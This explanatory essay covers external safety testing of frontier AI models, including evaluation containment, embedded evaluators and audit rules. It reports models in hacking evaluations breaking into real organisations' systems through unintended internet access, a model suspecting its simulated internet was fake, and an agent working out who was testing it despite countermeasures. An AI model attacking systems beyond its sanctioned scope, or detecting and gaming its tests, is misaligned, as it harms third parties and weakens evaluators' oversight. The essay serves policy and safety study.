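AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse warning that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

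Specialist firms had similar problems. In a test that Irregular ran on OpenAI models, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI reports that Irregular paused the evaluations and notified the affected third parties. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to attack real systems in a few cases.

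Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The rate, one incident in 47,000 runs, is far below the share in AISI's test, though the tasks and internet access differed. Even a rate this low produces several incidents when a developer runs this many tests. Together with the Hugging Face break-in, these cases involve two developers, a contractor and a government institute, so moving all testing back inside the companies wouldn't solve the problem.

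Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations. AISI had stopped all evaluations related to its incident and cut off internal access to its most capable models, but it was able to test GPT-6 Astra about a month later. Pausing evaluations is sensible when testers don't know how far a problem extends, but models keep improving during the pause.

### Realism against containment

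AISI has since required its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the remaining work (AISI).

These measures make tests safer but can make them less informative. A criminal can use the whole internet to find tools and research a target, so a model confined to a closed network may look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. Testers could supply an approved set of tools, but they may leave out one the model would have used.

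A simulated internet lets a model attack outside targets without hurting anyone, but the model may suspect that the internet isn't real, as GPT-6 Astra often did in AISI's tests. Models can also learn a lot from small traces. In April, an open-source agent inside AISI's sandbox worked out which organisation was testing it, despite the institute's countermeasures.

A monitor that blocks actions in real time keeps the test more realistic, but the testers never learn what would have happened after a blocked action. If 60% of runs would have succeeded and the monitor wrongly stops a tenth of those, the measured success rate falls to 54%. Testers should report interrupted runs separately instead of counting them as failures.

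A reasonable compromise is to use closed networks for most runs and reserve live access, with a person watching, for questions that need it. This would have limited the damage in July with a modest loss of realism, because AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could download tools. Measuring how a model researches an unfamiliar target would still be hard, and this may matter more as models get better at planning whole attacks.

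Containment also makes outside testing more expensive. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its own staff use Astra with tools, and that monitoring must be able to alert a person to stop the work. If developers demand the same of outsiders, a small non-profit will need security engineers and on-call staff before it can begin. Developers have good reason to ask for this when they hand over a model with its safeguards off, but fewer groups may then be able to test it.

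### Evaluators inside the company

Testing shortly before release is too late for some of these dangers. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testers should start earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow this through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow a model's development.

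Anthropic plans to give outside testers access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

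OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with assessors. It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator depends on staff who feel free to talk. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to talk.

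Embedding outside evaluators with the developer could solve several of the problems with time and access. An evaluator who has followed a model for months doesn't need to learn how it works in three days, and can check whether a late change to the safeguards had the intended effect. Embedded evaluators could also investigate incidents by interviewing staff and examining how training may have encouraged the model's behaviour.

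It does much less for independence. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, but Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A firm that expects further contracts has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to. Non-profits face a similar pressure when they depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side."

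To protect trade secrets, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would spread the few experienced groups even more thinly. It would also make companies harder to compare, because different people would examine each one.

Tests have limits that better access can't remove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the settings testers used. Embedded evaluators can at least compare test results with what the model does in employees' daily work, which most outsiders never see.

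### Turning access into a duty

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company could change evaluators, or stop using them, after a report it disliked.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, and when they looked for suitable evaluators early enough but couldn't find any. The first exception relies on the company's own judgment about safety. The second could become common if few groups can afford the necessary containment, or if each may work for only one company at a time.

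Illinois's audit law and California's auditor registry address different weaknesses in voluntary testing. A legal duty to be audited can stop a company from avoiding outside scrutiny, while a registry can make it easier to find auditors and check their qualifications and business ties. Under either approach, auditors still need enough time and the right version of the model to do a useful audit. If an audit law is loosely written, a company could satisfy it with an audit of its paperwork, without anyone trying to break the model's safeguards.

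The case for making some outside testing compulsory is strong, because the companies that benefit from a favourable result currently choose the evaluator, control access and often pay for the work. State institutes depend less on those companies for money and, as AISI argued in 2024, can use national security expertise that private testers lack. But the Mythos 5.1 case shows that a state institute without a legal right to test foreign models can lose access too.

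Developers' objections are mostly reasons to set conditions on outside testers' access, not to refuse it. Rules could require secure facilities and protect trade secrets while giving testers a minimum number of working days with the final version of the model. They could also require each report to state how long the testers had, which safeguards were on, how much computing power they used and whether the company removed anything from the report. These details would let readers judge how thorough the testing was without revealing how the model works.
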